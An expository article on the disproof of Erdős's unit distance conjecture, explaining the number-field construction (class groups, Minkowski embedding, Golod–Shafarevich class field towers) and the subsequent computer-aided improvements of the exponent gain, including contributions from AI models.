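After reading the AI's proof, Sawin noticed that a single split prime p is enough. For each of its f conjugate pairs, he uses P^a·P̄^(k−a), with a from 0 to k, instead of choosing either P or P̄. There are now k + 1 choices for each pair, so the same sorting produces at least (k + 1)^f/h(K) numbers of absolute value 1, with common denominator p^(2k). The condition γ > 0 becomes k + 1 > H, which holds once k is large enough.

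Repeating a prime works poorly in Erdős's grid, where 5^k gives only 4(k + 1) vectors, because Q(i) has only one conjugate pair of primes above 5. In a field of degree f, the factor k + 1 occurs once for each of the f pairs, so the count grows exponentially in f even when k is fixed.

Alon and colleagues did this with p = 101. For the fields they chose, h(K) is at most H^f with H = (2·3·5·7·11·13·17)², about 2.6 × 10^11. They set k to about 7.6 × 10^17, far more than H, because their simpler way of turning steps into points needs an extra factor of about 2.9 million per degree. The common denominator 101^(2k) has about 3 × 10^18 digits. The theorem still holds because this denominator is the same for every field in the sequence, but its size makes the exponent gain minute.

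Using sixty different primes once each would give 2^60 choices, which is more than 7.6 × 10^17, with a far smaller denominator. But all sixty primes would then have to split completely in every field of the sequence. OpenAI's model used this approach, with t primes and k = 1. Alon and colleagues considered its argument slightly more difficult than the single-prime argument.

### A precedent in the study of class groups

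Number theorists had already compared small split primes with ideal classes, in work that OpenAI's paper does not cite. In *Reflection principles and bounds for class group torsion*, Ellenberg and Venkatesh wanted to bound the ℓ-torsion of a class group, the set of classes whose ℓ-th power is the principal class. They credited the idea of using small split primes for this to Kannan Soundararajan and, independently, Philippe Michel.

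Pierce described the argument for Q(√−d) and an odd prime ℓ. Let p₁ and p₂ be different primes that split in the field, both smaller than d^(1/(2ℓ))/4 and neither dividing 2d. Let P₁ and P₂ be prime ideals above them. If the classes of P₁ and P₂ differed only by an ℓ-torsion class, then (P₁·P̄₂)^ℓ would consist of the multiples of a single number (y + z√−d)/2, with y and z whole numbers. Taking norms gives 4(p₁p₂)^ℓ = y² + dz². The left side is smaller than d, so z must be 0. But then 4(p₁p₂)^ℓ would be a perfect square, which is impossible for odd ℓ. M such primes therefore give M classes, no two of which differ by an ℓ-torsion class, so the ℓ-torsion makes up at most 1/M of the class group.

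Ellenberg's *Points of low height on P1 over number fields* summarized the general method as showing that a field has many ideals of small height (a measure of size), none of which are principal. For Q(√D) and ℓ = 3, he and Venkatesh bounded the ℓ-torsion of the class group by roughly |D|^(1/3), compared with about |D|^(1/2) from the size of the whole class group. Widmer (2026), in *A short remark on the ℓ-torsion part of class groups*, called their lemma the most important tool for bounding ℓ-torsion.

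Ellenberg and Venkatesh used the fact that small ideals could not have a principal ratio, so the class group had to contain many classes outside the torsion. The disproof uses so many ideals that such ratios are unavoidable, and each one gives a unit step. Alon and colleagues noted that the earlier argument needs only one element of the field, whereas the disproof needs exponentially many. They also noted that the exact size of the denominator was crucial for Ellenberg and Venkatesh but does not affect whether the unit distance theorem holds. Mathematicians had already counted numbers of absolute value 1 in a fixed CM field, but Alon and colleagues considered it new to let the degree of the field tend to infinity.

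## Turning those numbers into points in the plane

Each field in the sequence supplies at least e^(γf) numbers u of absolute value 1, all with the common denominator D = Q². Adding such a u to a complex number moves it a distance of exactly 1. Getting many unit distance pairs therefore requires a finite set of points in which enough of these moves end at another point of the set. The geometric half of OpenAI's proof finds this set in a space of many dimensions and then projects it onto the plane.

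### A lattice in f complex coordinates

When K has degree greater than 2, a disc in the plane contains infinitely many integers of K, so the construction has to bound their size in every embedding. The number of points then grows like a volume in many dimensions instead of an area. The rewritten version of the model's chain of thought that OpenAI published includes the comment "The bookkeeping may kill the gain" on this point.

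The standard way to keep track of all embeddings is the *Minkowski embedding*. The 2f embeddings of K into the complex numbers form f conjugate pairs. Choose one from each pair, call them σ₁ to σ_f, and send each x in K to the point

Φ(x) = (σ₁(x), σ₂(x), …, σ_f(x)).

This point lies in C^f, the space with f complex coordinates, or 2f real ones.

Tao used the field Q(i, √3) as an example in *A digestion of unit distance constructions*. Here f = 2, and the second coordinate is the first with √3 replaced by −√3. The powers of 2 − √3 converge to zero in the plane, but they map to (0.268, 3.732), (0.072, 13.93) and so on, with the second coordinate growing without bound.

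The same happens in every K. The norm of a nonzero integer of K is the square of the product of the absolute values of its f coordinates. The norm is a positive whole number, so the product is at least 1 and the absolute values cannot all be less than 1. The integers of K therefore form a lattice in C^f, a regular array of points that is closed under addition and subtraction and has a minimum spacing. Dividing every point by D gives a finer lattice, Λ, which contains all the numbers u.

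Because K is a CM field, each u has absolute value 1 in every coordinate. Its ordinary length in C^f is √f, which grows with the degree. The proof therefore measures length in C^f by the largest absolute value among the coordinates, so that every u has length 1 whatever the degree.

### A window and a well-chosen shift

The *window* is the set of all points of C^f whose coordinates have absolute value at most R, which is a product of f discs of radius R. The construction applies a suitable shift to the whole lattice and then uses the lattice points inside the window.

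Some moves lead out of the window. In a single coordinate, z and z + u both lie in the disc of radius R exactly when z lies in the overlap of two such discs with centres 1 apart. Let ρ be the area of this overlap divided by the area of one disc. For large R, ρ is about 1 − 2/(πR). A point stays in the window exactly when it stays in the disc in all f coordinates, so the fraction of the window that a move keeps inside is ρ^f.

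| R | ρ | ρ^f for f = 10 | ρ^f for f = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.685 | 0.023 | 4 × 10^−17 |
| 10 | 0.936 | 0.52 | 0.0014 |
| 100 | 0.9936 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.99936 | 0.994 | 0.94 |

For any fixed R, this share falls exponentially as f grows. But the number of moves rises exponentially, so it is enough to choose R so that the share falls more slowly than the number of moves rises. OpenAI requires log ρ > −γ/2, which leaves at least half of the exponent γ.

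These shares are volumes, but the construction requires counts of lattice points, and a particular lattice could have its points in unhelpful places. An averaging argument avoids having to know where the points are. If the lattice is shifted by a random amount, with all shifts equally likely, a region of volume W contains W/V lattice points on average, where V is the volume of one cell of the lattice.

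Apply this first to the window, which has volume (πR²)^f. The average number of points in it is (πR²)^f/V. Now take one move u. The points x for which x and x + u are both in the window fill a region of volume (ρπR²)^f, so on average there are (ρπR²)^f/V of them. Adding this up over the whole set U of moves gives

average number of moves inside the window = |U| × ρ^f × average number of points.

At least one shift that puts points in the window has |U|ρ^f or more moves per point, because otherwise the average number of moves would be too low. Since |U| is at least e^(γf) and ρ^f is greater than e^(−γf/2), that shift has at least e^(γf/2) moves per point.

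With the invented values used earlier (t = 10 and H = 500), γ is about 0.717. A field of degree f = 100 then has at least 1.4 × 10^31 moves. A window with R = 10 keeps 0.14% of them on average, which still leaves about 1.9 × 10^28 for each point.

The cell volume V appears in both averages and cancels, so the argument works without estimating how many points the window contains. The volume depends on the discriminant of K, a whole number that measures how sparse the lattice of integers is. In OpenAI's version, the discriminant therefore affects the argument only through the class number.

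Alon and colleagues used a simpler count in which V does not cancel. None of the moves can take a point in the smaller window of radius R − 1 outside the window of radius R. They bounded the number of points in the small window from below by averaging, and the number in the large window from above by a separate packing argument. The gap between these two bounds produces the extra factor of about 2.9 million per degree in their proof.

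### From f coordinates to one

Let X be the set of lattice points in the window for the shift just found. To get points in the plane, we keep only the first coordinate of each. Any other coordinate would work equally well.

Distinct points of X have different first coordinates, so they give different points in the plane. The difference between two points of X is Φ(β/D) for some integer β of K. If their first coordinates were equal, σ₁(β) would be 0. A field embedding sends only 0 to 0, so β would be 0 and the two points would be the same. The planar set P therefore has exactly as many points as X, namely n.

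Distances usually change under a projection. Two lattice points that differ by 2 − √3, for example, are 0.268 apart in one coordinate and 3.732 apart in the other. The moves in U are exceptions, because all their coordinates have absolute value 1. If x and x + u are both in X, their images in the plane are exactly distance 1 apart. Each unit distance pair comes from at most two moves, one in each direction, so

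ν(P) ≥ ½ e^(γf/2) n.

There may be other unit distances in P that have nothing to do with U, but the proof does not need them.

The field Q(i, √3) gives a small numerical example. The twelve powers of (√3 + i)/2 are integers of the field and have absolute value 1 in both embeddings, so D can be 1. In the plane, they are steps of length 1 in twelve directions, 30 degrees apart. One cell of the lattice has volume 3, so a window with R = 10 contains (100π)²/3 points on average, or about 32,900. For some shift, the points have an average of at least 12 × 0.936² neighbours, or about 10.5.

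This result is worse than that of a square grid with 181 points on each side, which has nearly the same number of points and averages 24.9 neighbours per point at distance √1105. A single field of low degree cannot do as well as the grid, and the theorem depends entirely on what happens as f grows.

### How many points there can be

At this stage the number of neighbours is exponential in f, but the conjecture concerns powers of n. If n grew much faster than exponentially in f, the gain would be a smaller and smaller power of n. So the proof needs an upper bound on n. The average number of points doesn't give this bound, because the shift chosen above might put far more points in the window than an average shift would.

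Let β/D again be the difference between two different points of X. The absolute values of the f coordinates of β have a product of at least 1, so those of β/D have a product of at least D^(−f). At least one coordinate of β/D therefore has absolute value 1/D or more, so any two points of X are at least 1/D apart when distance is measured by the largest coordinate difference.

Now surround each point by a small copy of the window, with radius 1/(2D) instead of R. The interiors of these copies do not overlap, and all of them fit into a window of radius R + 1/(2D). Each is a product of f discs, so its volume is proportional to the radius to the power 2f. Comparing volumes gives

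n ≤ (1 + 2RD)^(2f) ≤ (4RD)^(2f).

With B = 2 log(4RD), this becomes n ≤ e^(Bf). The model's original answer contained the same packing argument with an unspecified constant in place of the 4.

### The exponent

The last step is to rewrite the gain in terms of n. Since n ≤ e^(Bf), the degree f is at least log n/B, so e^(γf/2) is at least n^(γ/(2B)). Therefore

ν(P) ≥ ½ n^(1 + γ/(2B)).

Giving up half of the extra exponent removes the factor ½ once n is large, and leaves ν(P) ≥ n^(1+δ) with

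δ = γ/(4B), where B = 2 log(4RD).

One factor of 2 in the 4 comes from the choice of R, and the other from absorbing the ½.

The sets must also become arbitrarily large, and they do. P has n points, so it has at most n² ordered pairs. At least e^(γf/2) n of these are at unit distance, so n is at least e^(γf/2), which tends to infinity with f.

The order in which the constants are fixed matters. The sequence of fields and the t primes come first and determine γ, Q and D. R comes next and depends only on γ, and B and δ are fixed along with it. f grows only after all of these are fixed. If D or R had to increase with the degree, B would increase too, and δ would shrink towards zero.

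In Anthropic's alternative proof, *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, the steps have length 1 in the plane but can be long in other embeddings. The window therefore has to grow with the degree d, and its radius is d². As a result, log n is about 4d log d instead of a constant times d. The proof gives a lower bound of n^(1 + c·log log log n/log log n). The amount by which the exponent exceeds 1 tends to zero, but more slowly than a constant divided by log log n, so the bound refutes the strong form of Erdős's conjecture and leaves the weak form open.

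In OpenAI's formula, the denominator D is the main reason δ is so small. Suppose the ten primes in the invented example are the ten smallest of the form 4k + 1, from 5 to 89. Their product Q is about 10^15, so D is about 10^30. With R = 10, B is about 146 and δ is about 0.0012. Raising R to 1,000 would increase B only to about 155. Sawin reached his exponent of 1.014 by tightening these estimates and the rest of the proof.

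### What the sets look like

All n points of P lie in a disc of radius R, however large n becomes. Erdős's grid has a similar property. If m is about n/100, the rescaled grid is a square with sides about 10 units long, so it also becomes more crowded as n grows.

P differs from the grid in how its points are arranged. In the grid, the two coordinates in the plane determine which points belong, and the same small square repeats throughout. Each point of P has f − 1 further coordinates that the projection discards. The projection of the whole lattice Λ is dense in the plane, so every spot in the disc has projected lattice points arbitrarily close to it. Nearly all of them are missing from P because at least one of their discarded coordinates is larger than R. Selecting points by their discarded coordinates in this way also produces patterns that model the atoms of quasicrystals, which are ordered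 but never repeat.

A drawing would show little, even for Q(i, √3). With R = 10, the disc has about 105 points per unit of area, spread evenly. If one unit were drawn as one centimetre, the points would be about a millimetre apart, and more than 170,000 overlapping segments would join the unit distance pairs. For the invented example with f = 100, the packing bound allows up to 10^6324 points in a disc of the same size. In the proof by Alon and colleagues, each additional degree multiplies the bound on n by a number with about 6 × 10^18 digits.

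Small examples would also be misleading, because the grid has more unit-distance pairs at any size one could draw. In the invented example, the guaranteed n^(1+δ) pairs outnumber the grid's only when n has more than 10^240 digits.

Another obstacle to an exact picture is that the proof does not identify the points. cuberoot.me's *Planar Unit Distance Problem* notes that the fields come from an existence theorem, which gives no procedure for writing them down. The proof also does not specify which ideals share a class in the pigeonhole step or which shift to use in the averaging step.

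The published pictures therefore show something else. The picture in OpenAI's announcement shows the old rescaled square grid. Globaia drew 625 dots by adding multiples of four vectors in the plane, with each multiplier a whole number from −2 to 2, which gives some idea of how a four-dimensional lattice looks when flattened. The interactive web page *Erdős unit distance problem* describes its dots as a "browser cartoon".

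## Building number fields of growing degree

The argument so far assumes a sequence of totally real fields L whose degree f tends to infinity. The same t primes must split completely in all of them, and the class number of K = L(i) must stay below H^f for some constant H smaller than 2^t. It is easy to construct fields of high degree, or fields in which a given prime splits, but hard to keep the class number small at the same time. Number theorists do this by bounding the root discriminant.

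### Ramification and the root discriminant

A prime *ramifies* in a number field if its factorization into prime ideals has a repeated factor. For example, 2 ramifies in Q(i), because 2 = −i(1 + i)², and 5 ramifies in Q(√5), because 5 = (√5)². The primes that ramify in a field are exactly the prime factors of its discriminant, so there are only finitely many. The absolute value of the discriminant is 4 for Q(i), 12 for Q(√3) and 144 for Q(i, √3).

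Discriminants grow quickly with the degree, so number theorists compare fields of different degrees by their *root discriminant*, the absolute value of the discriminant raised to the power 1/degree. For Q(i, √3) this is 144^(1/4), or about 3.46. If K has root discriminant A, one cell of its lattice of integers in C^f has volume (A/2)^f.

The most obvious way to raise the degree is to adjoin more square roots, but this also raises the root discriminant. Adjoining √5, √13, √17 and √29 to the rational numbers in turn gives fields of degree 2, 4, 8 and 16, with root discriminants of about 2.2, 8.1, 33 and 179. Each new square root adds a ramified prime q and multiplies the root discriminant by √q. Because of this growth, the fields built from many square roots in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* refute only the strong form of the conjecture. That post describes the towers in OpenAI's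 proof as the most efficient way to control discriminants.

An *unramified* extension avoids the growth. This is a field M containing F in which no prime ideal of F acquires a repeated factor and no real embedding of F becomes complex. Up to sign, the discriminant of M is the discriminant of F raised to the power of the degree of M over F, so M and F have the same root discriminant. For example, Q(√−5) has discriminant −20 and root discriminant √20. Adjoining i gives a field of degree 4 with discriminant 400, and 400^(1/4) is again √20. The primes 2 and 5 ramify in Q(√−5) but ramify no further in the larger field.

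A bound on the root discriminant also limits the class number. By a theorem of Minkowski, every ideal class contains an ideal whose norm is at most the square root of the absolute discriminant. In Q(√−5) that limit is about 4.47. Five ideals have norm 4 or less, so there are at most five classes (in fact there are two). In a field of degree n with root discriminant A, the limit is A^(n/2). The number of ideals of norm m is at most the number of ways to write m as an ordered product of n positive integers. Summing over all m up to the limit gives at most C^n ideals, where C depends only on A, so a bounded root discriminant gives h(K) ≤ H^f for some constant H. Alon and colleagues used a simpler bound: for fields of degree at least 4, the class number is at most the absolute discriminant.

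If the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, the root discriminants in an infinite tower of totally real fields must eventually reach about 215. For fields without real embeddings, the lower limit is about 45. *Cutting towers of number fields* (Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, 2019) gives these as the best lower limits that follow from the hypothesis. The disproof does not need root discriminants close to these limits, because any constant upper bound is enough.

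### Class field towers

The *Galois group* of M over F consists of all maps of M to itself that preserve addition and multiplication and leave every element of F unchanged. For the extensions used here, its size equals the degree of M over F. The *Hilbert class field* of F is its largest unramified extension with a commutative Galois group. Its degree over F is the class number of F, and every ideal of F becomes principal in it.

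The Hilbert class field of Q(√−5) is the field Q(√−5, i) from the example above. In this larger field, the nonprincipal ideal P above 3 becomes principal, with generator (√5 + i)/(1 + i).

If the larger field's own class group is not trivial, that field has a still larger Hilbert class field, and so on. This chain is the *class field tower* of F, and all its fields have the same root discriminant. For Q(√−5), the tower stops after one step because Q(√−5, i) has class number 1.

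In 1925 Philipp Furtwängler asked whether every such tower stops. Vilà Casadevall (2023), in *The Golod–Shafarevich inequality and the class field tower problem*, shows that this is equivalent to asking whether every number field lies inside one with class number 1. There was no clear indication of which answer to expect until 1964, when Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved that some towers never stop. The disproof needs one of these towers. A tower ends if it reaches a field with class number 1, so the disproof cannot eliminate the class group by going further up.

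### The Golod–Shafarevich criterion

Golod and Shafarevich fixed a prime p and combined all the fields that can be reached from F by unramified steps of degree p. They then studied the Galois group G of the combined field over F, instead of listing the fields in an infinite tower. If G is infinite, F has unramified extensions of arbitrarily high degree. Number theorists call G a *pro-p group* because the size of every finite quotient of G is a power of p.

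A group can be described by *generators*, whose products give all its members, and *relations*, the equations that make some of these products equal. The Galois group of Q(i, √3) over the rational numbers has generators a, which changes the sign of i, and b, which changes the sign of √3. Its relations are a² = 1, b² = 1 and ab = ba. Without relations, a and b would have infinitely many different products.

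By the Golod–Shafarevich criterion, a finite group of prime-power size whose smallest generating set has d > 0 elements needs more than d²/4 relations. A pro-p group with d generators and at most d²/4 relations must therefore be infinite. For example, five independent sign changes generate a finite group with 32 members. The criterion requires more than 6.25 relations, and this group needs 15: five to make the squares trivial and ten to make the generators commute.

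The theorem rests on counting products. Let c_n be the number of independent products of length n. Placing each of the d generators in front of each product of length n − 1 gives d·c_(n−1) candidates. A relation makes one combination of products of length two redundant, and any product of length n − 2 can follow that combination. So r relations remove at most r·c_(n−2) candidates, and

c_n ≥ d·c_(n−1) − r·c_(n−2).

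With five generators and six relations, this guarantees at least 1, 5, 19, 65, 211, … products of length 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, …, and the numbers keep growing. With seven relations, the same calculation gives 1, 5, 18, 55, 149 and eventually a negative number, so it no longer rules out a finite group. The threshold is r = d²/4. Groups need a more careful count because their relations can mix products of different lengths, but the threshold is the same.

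Golod and Shafarevich's original threshold was slightly weaker, (d − 1)²/4. Vilà Casadevall credits the improvement to d²/4 to Ernest Vinberg and Peter Roquette.

A bound on relations that Shafarevich had proved a year earlier makes the criterion useful for number fields. In an unramified tower, the number of relations exceeds the number of generators by at most a constant that depends on the degree of F. The number of relations therefore grows like d, while the threshold grows like d².

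The alternative proof in *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent* applies this directly. It starts from Q(√D), where D is the product of the eight primes from 3 to 23. The Galois group of the 2-power tower has at least six generators and at most two more relations than generators. If it has six generators, it has at most eight relations, which is below the threshold of 9. The gap is wider if it has more generators.

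### Forcing a prime to split

In an infinite tower, a chosen prime may split in the first few fields and then stop splitting. The *Frobenius element* of an unramified prime q is the member of the Galois group that acts like raising to the q-th power, modulo a prime ideal above q. The prime q splits completely exactly when this element is the identity. In Q(i), for example, 5 splits because i⁵ = i, which makes its Frobenius element the identity. The prime 7 does not split, because i⁷ = −i and its Frobenius element is complex conjugation.

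To make q split completely in every field, one can add a relation to the Galois group that makes the Frobenius element of q trivial. The resulting group is the Galois group of a smaller tower, which contains only the fields of the original tower in which q splits completely. If this group is infinite, the smaller tower still contains fields of arbitrarily high degree.

The extra relation could also remove a generator, which would lower the threshold. To prevent this, one uses only primes that split completely in the first layer of the tower, the field generated by all the steps of degree p directly above the base field. The Frobenius elements of these primes are products of p-th powers and commutators, so making them trivial leaves d unchanged. Chebotarev's density theorem implies that there are infinitely many such primes. About one prime in N splits completely in a Galois extension of the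 rational numbers of degree N.

When the base field is the rational numbers, forcing a prime to split adds one relation to the group. If the group has d generators and starts with at most d relations, up to about d²/4 − d primes can be forced to split, so the number grows quadratically with d.

### Six ramified primes and one split prime

In a small example, Alon and colleagues started from the rational numbers and allowed only the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 to ramify. Their tower consists of totally real fields whose degree is a power of 2. In such fields, an odd prime p contributes a factor of less than p to the root discriminant, however high the degree. The root discriminant of each field L in the tower is therefore less than the product of the six primes, 255,255, and the root discriminant of K = L(i) is less than twice that.

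The first layer of the tower adjoins only square roots. Adjoining √3, √7 or √11 alone would make 2 ramify, because these primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Adjoining the square root of a product of two of them does not. The first layer is therefore Q(√5, √13, √17, √21, √33), which has degree 32. These five square roots are independent, so d = 5, and general bounds show that at most five relations are needed.

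The prime to be split is 101. It splits completely in the first layer and in Q(i), because each of the following numbers has a square root modulo 101:

| Number | −1 | 5 | 13 | 17 | 21 | 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root modulo 101 | 10 | 45 | 35 | 44 | 18 | 29 |

For instance, 45² = 2025, which is 5 more than 20 × 101. About one prime in 64 passes all six tests, and 101 is the smallest that does.

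Forcing 101 to split in the whole tower brings the number of relations to at most six. This is below the threshold of 5²/4 = 6.25, so the group is infinite and the tower never stops. A second forced prime could bring the total to seven, which exceeds the threshold. The example also depends on the improved criterion, since the original threshold of (d − 1)²/4 is only 4.

One split prime is enough here because the proof uses its prime ideals many times. OpenAI's version uses each split prime only once, so its tower needs far more ramified primes. The table below still uses the 2-power towers and the class number bound of Alon and colleagues, with the first d + 1 odd primes ramified. The method works when t exceeds log₂ H.

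| Generators d | Ramified odd primes | Primes t that can be forced to split | log₂ H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 38 |
| 10 | 11 | 15 | 86 |
| 20 | 21 | 80 | 203 |
| 57 | 58 | 755 | 750 |
| 100 | 101 | 2,400 | 1,496 |

The split primes first give an advantage at d = 57. They would have to split completely in a first layer so large that only about one prime in 3 × 10^17 does, which makes the common denominator of the unit steps enormous.

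### The model's cubic towers

OpenAI's model made the same trade between ramified and split primes, but in towers whose steps have degree 3. It took the first ℓ primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 3 (7, 13, 19, 31, ...). For each such prime r, exactly one cubic field has a Galois group of size 3 and ramifies only at r. For r = 7, the number 2cos(2π/7), a root of x³ + x² − 2x − 1, generates this field.

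Combining the ℓ cubic fields gives a field M of degree 3^ℓ. As the base of its tower, the model chose a cubic field F inside M in which all ℓ primes ramify. Each of these primes is the cube of a prime ideal in F, and that ideal factors into distinct primes in M, so M is unramified over F. For the primes 7 and 13, F has discriminant 91² and M, which has degree 9, has discriminant 91⁶. Both have root discriminant 91^(2/3), or about 20.2.

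Getting from F to M takes ℓ − 1 independent cubic steps, so the Galois group of the full unramified 3-power tower over F has at least ℓ − 1 generators. OpenAI's paper bounds the number of relations by d plus an unspecified constant, and Shafarevich's general bound shows that this constant can be 2. The model then forced t primes to split, where t is d²/100 rounded down. Each of these primes has three prime ideals above it in F and adds three relations, so the total is at most d + 2 + 3t. At d = 10, the smallest value for which t is not zero, this gives 15 relations against a threshold of 25. The margin widens as d grows, so the tower is infinite.

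The last step is to compare 2^t with the class number. The root discriminant of F is D^(2/3), where D is the product of the ℓ ramified primes. The largest of these primes is about 2ℓ log ℓ, so log D is roughly ℓ log ℓ. Adjoining i at most doubles the root discriminant, so the constant H in the class number bound is at most exp(C·ℓ log ℓ) for some fixed C. Since t is at least about ℓ²/100, log 2^t is at least about 0.007ℓ².

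When ℓ doubles, ℓ² quadruples, while ℓ log ℓ only slightly more than doubles. At ℓ = 10,000, for example, the logarithm of 2^t is at least about 693,000, while ℓ log ℓ is about 92,000. For any C, 2^t is greater than H once ℓ is large enough. The model could then fix ℓ and the split primes and let the degree of the fields in the tower tend to infinity.

Alon and colleagues found it unclear why the model used 3-power towers, though they noticed that its reasoning mentioned "nuisances" in 2-power towers. The model's final answer includes the short explanation that using 3 "avoids all dyadic infinite-prime issues". In a 2-power tower, a real embedding can become complex further up, and K = L(i) would then no longer be a CM field. A real embedding can become complex only if the Galois group has an element of order 2. A group whose order is a power of 3 has none, so the fields in the model's tower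 are automatically totally real.

According to Sawin, the move to 2-power towers followed a suggestion by Victor Wang, a contributor to the companion paper. It is enough to require from the start that all fields be totally real. The auxiliary cubic field is then unnecessary, and each split prime adds one relation instead of three. The first layer consists of ordinary square roots, so one can check by hand whether a prime splits in it. Using a single split prime also removes the need to let t grow faster than ℓ log ℓ.

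### Infinitely many split primes, and earlier uses of towers

The limit of d²/4 applies when only the number of relations is known. Hajir and colleagues used a finer version of the criterion, in which some relations count for less. If a pro-p group is finite, the expression 1 − dx + rx² is positive for every x between 0 and 1. At x = d/(2r) it equals 1 − d²/(4r), so r must exceed d²/4. In the finer version, a relation that affects only products of length k or more adds x^k instead of x², which is tiny when k is large.

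In the example with 101, d = 5 and r = 6, so the expression equals −1/24, or about −0.042, at x = 5/12. A further relation with k = 4 adds 0.030, and one relation for each k from 6 upwards adds 0.009 in total. The sum is still negative, so the group remains infinite even with infinitely many extra relations. Primes that split completely far enough up the tower have Frobenius elements that can serve as these extra relations, so infinitely many other primes can be forced to split along with 101.

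Hajir and colleagues proved such a result in general, answering Yasutaka Ihara's question of whether infinitely many primes can split completely in an infinite tower with bounded root discriminant. With the ramified primes fixed, t can be as large as one likes, so Alon and colleagues considered the model's balancing of t against ℓ "unnecessarily subtle". They adapted the theorem slightly so that all the split primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, as the unit distance construction requires.

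OpenAI's paper describes its towers as a special case of a method that Farshid Hajir and Christian Maire published in 2001. The method prescribes which primes may ramify and which must split. Hajir and Maire also introduced the idea of allowing limited ramification to find infinite towers with smaller root discriminants.

The companion paper traces the use of infinite class field towers outside number theory back to the 1980s. In 1986, Hendrik Lenstra used them to construct error-correcting codes, which are sets of words that stay distinguishable when some of their symbols change. A word in such a code lists the remainders of an integer of the field modulo many prime ideals, so having many small prime ideals helps there too. A year later, Simon Litsyn and Michael Tsfasman used lattices from these towers to pack spheres in high-dimensional spaces. A bounded root discriminant keeps the lattice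 cells from growing too fast while the points stay a minimum distance apart.

Alon and colleagues thought it natural to use high-dimensional lattices for codes and sphere packings, since both problems are high-dimensional. There was also at least one precedent in fixed dimension. Mikhail Belolipetsky and Alexander Lubotzky had used class field towers to count the lattices inside a single Lie group, a continuous group of symmetries.

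## How large the exponent is known to be

OpenAI had left the exponent gain δ unspecified. The first explicit value, about 6.24 × 10^−38, came from an example by Alon and colleagues that uses the split prime 101. Sawin raised it to 0.014114 on the same day. Five days later, the question-and-answer site MathOverflow had a claimed value of 0.03583.

The first value was so small partly because of the enormous common denominator and partly because Alon and colleagues, who needed only a positive gain, took the smallest power k for which the argument works. With that k, the guaranteed number of neighbours per point grows by a factor of only about 1 + 9 × 10^−19 per degree, and the excess over 1 comes from rounding k up to a whole number. Doubling k would have raised δ to about 2.5 × 10^−20.

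### What Sawin changed

Sawin kept the strategy of the proof and tightened every step. Because his lattice can be any ideal and his sorting needs no division by the conjugate, the denominators are no longer squared. For the same split primes, their product Q therefore contributes a quarter as much to log n.

The pigeonhole step also loses less, because the relative class number h(K)/h(L) replaces h(K). Sawin bounds this ratio with a theorem of Stéphane Louboutin, which gives about 52,000^f for Sawin's fields. Alon and colleagues used a cruder bound, the discriminant of K, which would be about (2.6 × 10^16)^f for the same fields.

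Sawin's largest change is to the choice of primes. OpenAI's construction requires primes that split completely in both the first layer and Q(i). With 13 ramified primes, only about one prime in 16,000 does, so the smallest is likely to be well above 10,000. Sawin allows the prime ideals of L above p to have norm p² instead of p, as long as each of them splits in two in K. Such a prime supplies half as many ideals for the same contribution to log n, but 2, 3, 5 and other small primes can now be used.

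To keep the norms at p² or below, he requires only the square of a Frobenius element to be trivial, not the element itself. Making a square trivial never removes a generator from a group whose order is a power of 2, so the Golod–Shafarevich threshold does not change. Hajir and colleagues had used the same argument earlier.

His towers also start from a quadratic field, Q(√P), where P is the product of the ramified primes. All further steps are unramified, so the root discriminant is √(4P). In the towers that Alon and colleagues built directly over the rational numbers, the corresponding bound was of order P.

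### The calculation behind 1.014

Sawin lets the 13 odd primes from 3 to 43 ramify and uses 22 auxiliary primes to supply the choices of ideals. The auxiliary primes are the ten primes from 2 to 29, plus 47, 71, 79, 97, 101, 107, 109, 139, 151, 163, 167 and 179.

The tower is infinite if the number of ramified primes plus the number of auxiliary primes plus 1 is at most (13 − 1)²/4 = 36. An auxiliary prime that splits in Q(√P) counts twice because it splits into two prime ideals, and each adds a relation. None of the 22 auxiliary primes splits, so the total is 13 + 22 + 1 = 36, exactly the limit. The list skips several primes after 29 because Sawin took only ramified primes and primes that stay prime in Q(√P).

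Each auxiliary prime p also has its own power k(p), like the k used for 101. Raising k(p) adds choices but also points. Raising k(2) from 49 to 50 adds 0.0143 to the logarithm of the number of neighbours for every unit it adds to log n. The overall rate is 0.0141, so this step is worthwhile, but the step from 50 to 51 is not, because its rate is only 0.0140. The same rule gives k(3) = 31, k(5) = 21 and k(p) = 6 for the largest primes on the list. The window has radius R = 72.

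For these values, the quantities in the construction grow by the following factors each time the degree f rises by one:

| Quantity | Factor per degree |
|---|---|
| Choices of ideals | 2.5 × 10^8 |
| Groups in the pigeonhole step | 104,000 |
| Guaranteed share of steps that stay in the window | 0.972 |
| Neighbours per point | 2,355 |
| Upper bound on the number of points | about 10^239 |

The number of neighbours is the number of choices divided by the number of groups, multiplied by the share. The exponent gain is the logarithm of 2,355 divided by the logarithm of the last entry. Sawin halves both logarithms, to 3.8822 and 275.055, and their quotient is 0.014114.

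### Better numbers in the same formula

Sawin wrote that he had not optimized any of these numbers very carefully, and suggested a computer search. People started on it within a day. Each result was a *certificate*, a list of primes, powers and a radius that anyone can put into his formula.

On 21 May the blogger nor reported an exponent of 1.03172 in *Improving the lower bound for the unit distance problem*, using 81 ramified and 1,264 auxiliary primes. The AI model GPT 5.5 Pro came up with the construction, with what nor called "mild steering". More ramified primes help because the limit on relations grows quadratically with their number, here from 36 to 1,600, while the logarithm of the root discriminant grows only slightly faster than linearly. The division becomes 168.75 / 5,319.6, or about 0.03172.

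The number of ramified primes matters less once it is large enough. Christopher Bryan reached an exponent of 1.031035 with 50 ramified primes and 549 auxiliary ones. On the Erdős Problems forum, a user called mlewko posted an exponent of 1.03184 with 74 ramified primes, again using data from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, according to *Erdős unit distance exponent*, a page in a collection of mathematical constants on Terence Tao's GitHub site. On MathOverflow, a user called spiderduckpig then swapped a few of the 74 primes, which raised the exponent slightly to 1.03190.

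In *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates*, Emmerich (2026) treated the search as a nonlinear integer optimization problem. The unknowns are the two sets of primes, the powers and the radius, and the goal is to maximize δ without exceeding the limit on relations. A prime that splits in the quadratic field counts as two toward this limit, and any other prime counts as one. This resembles a knapsack problem, in which items of different weight and value must fit in a limited space.

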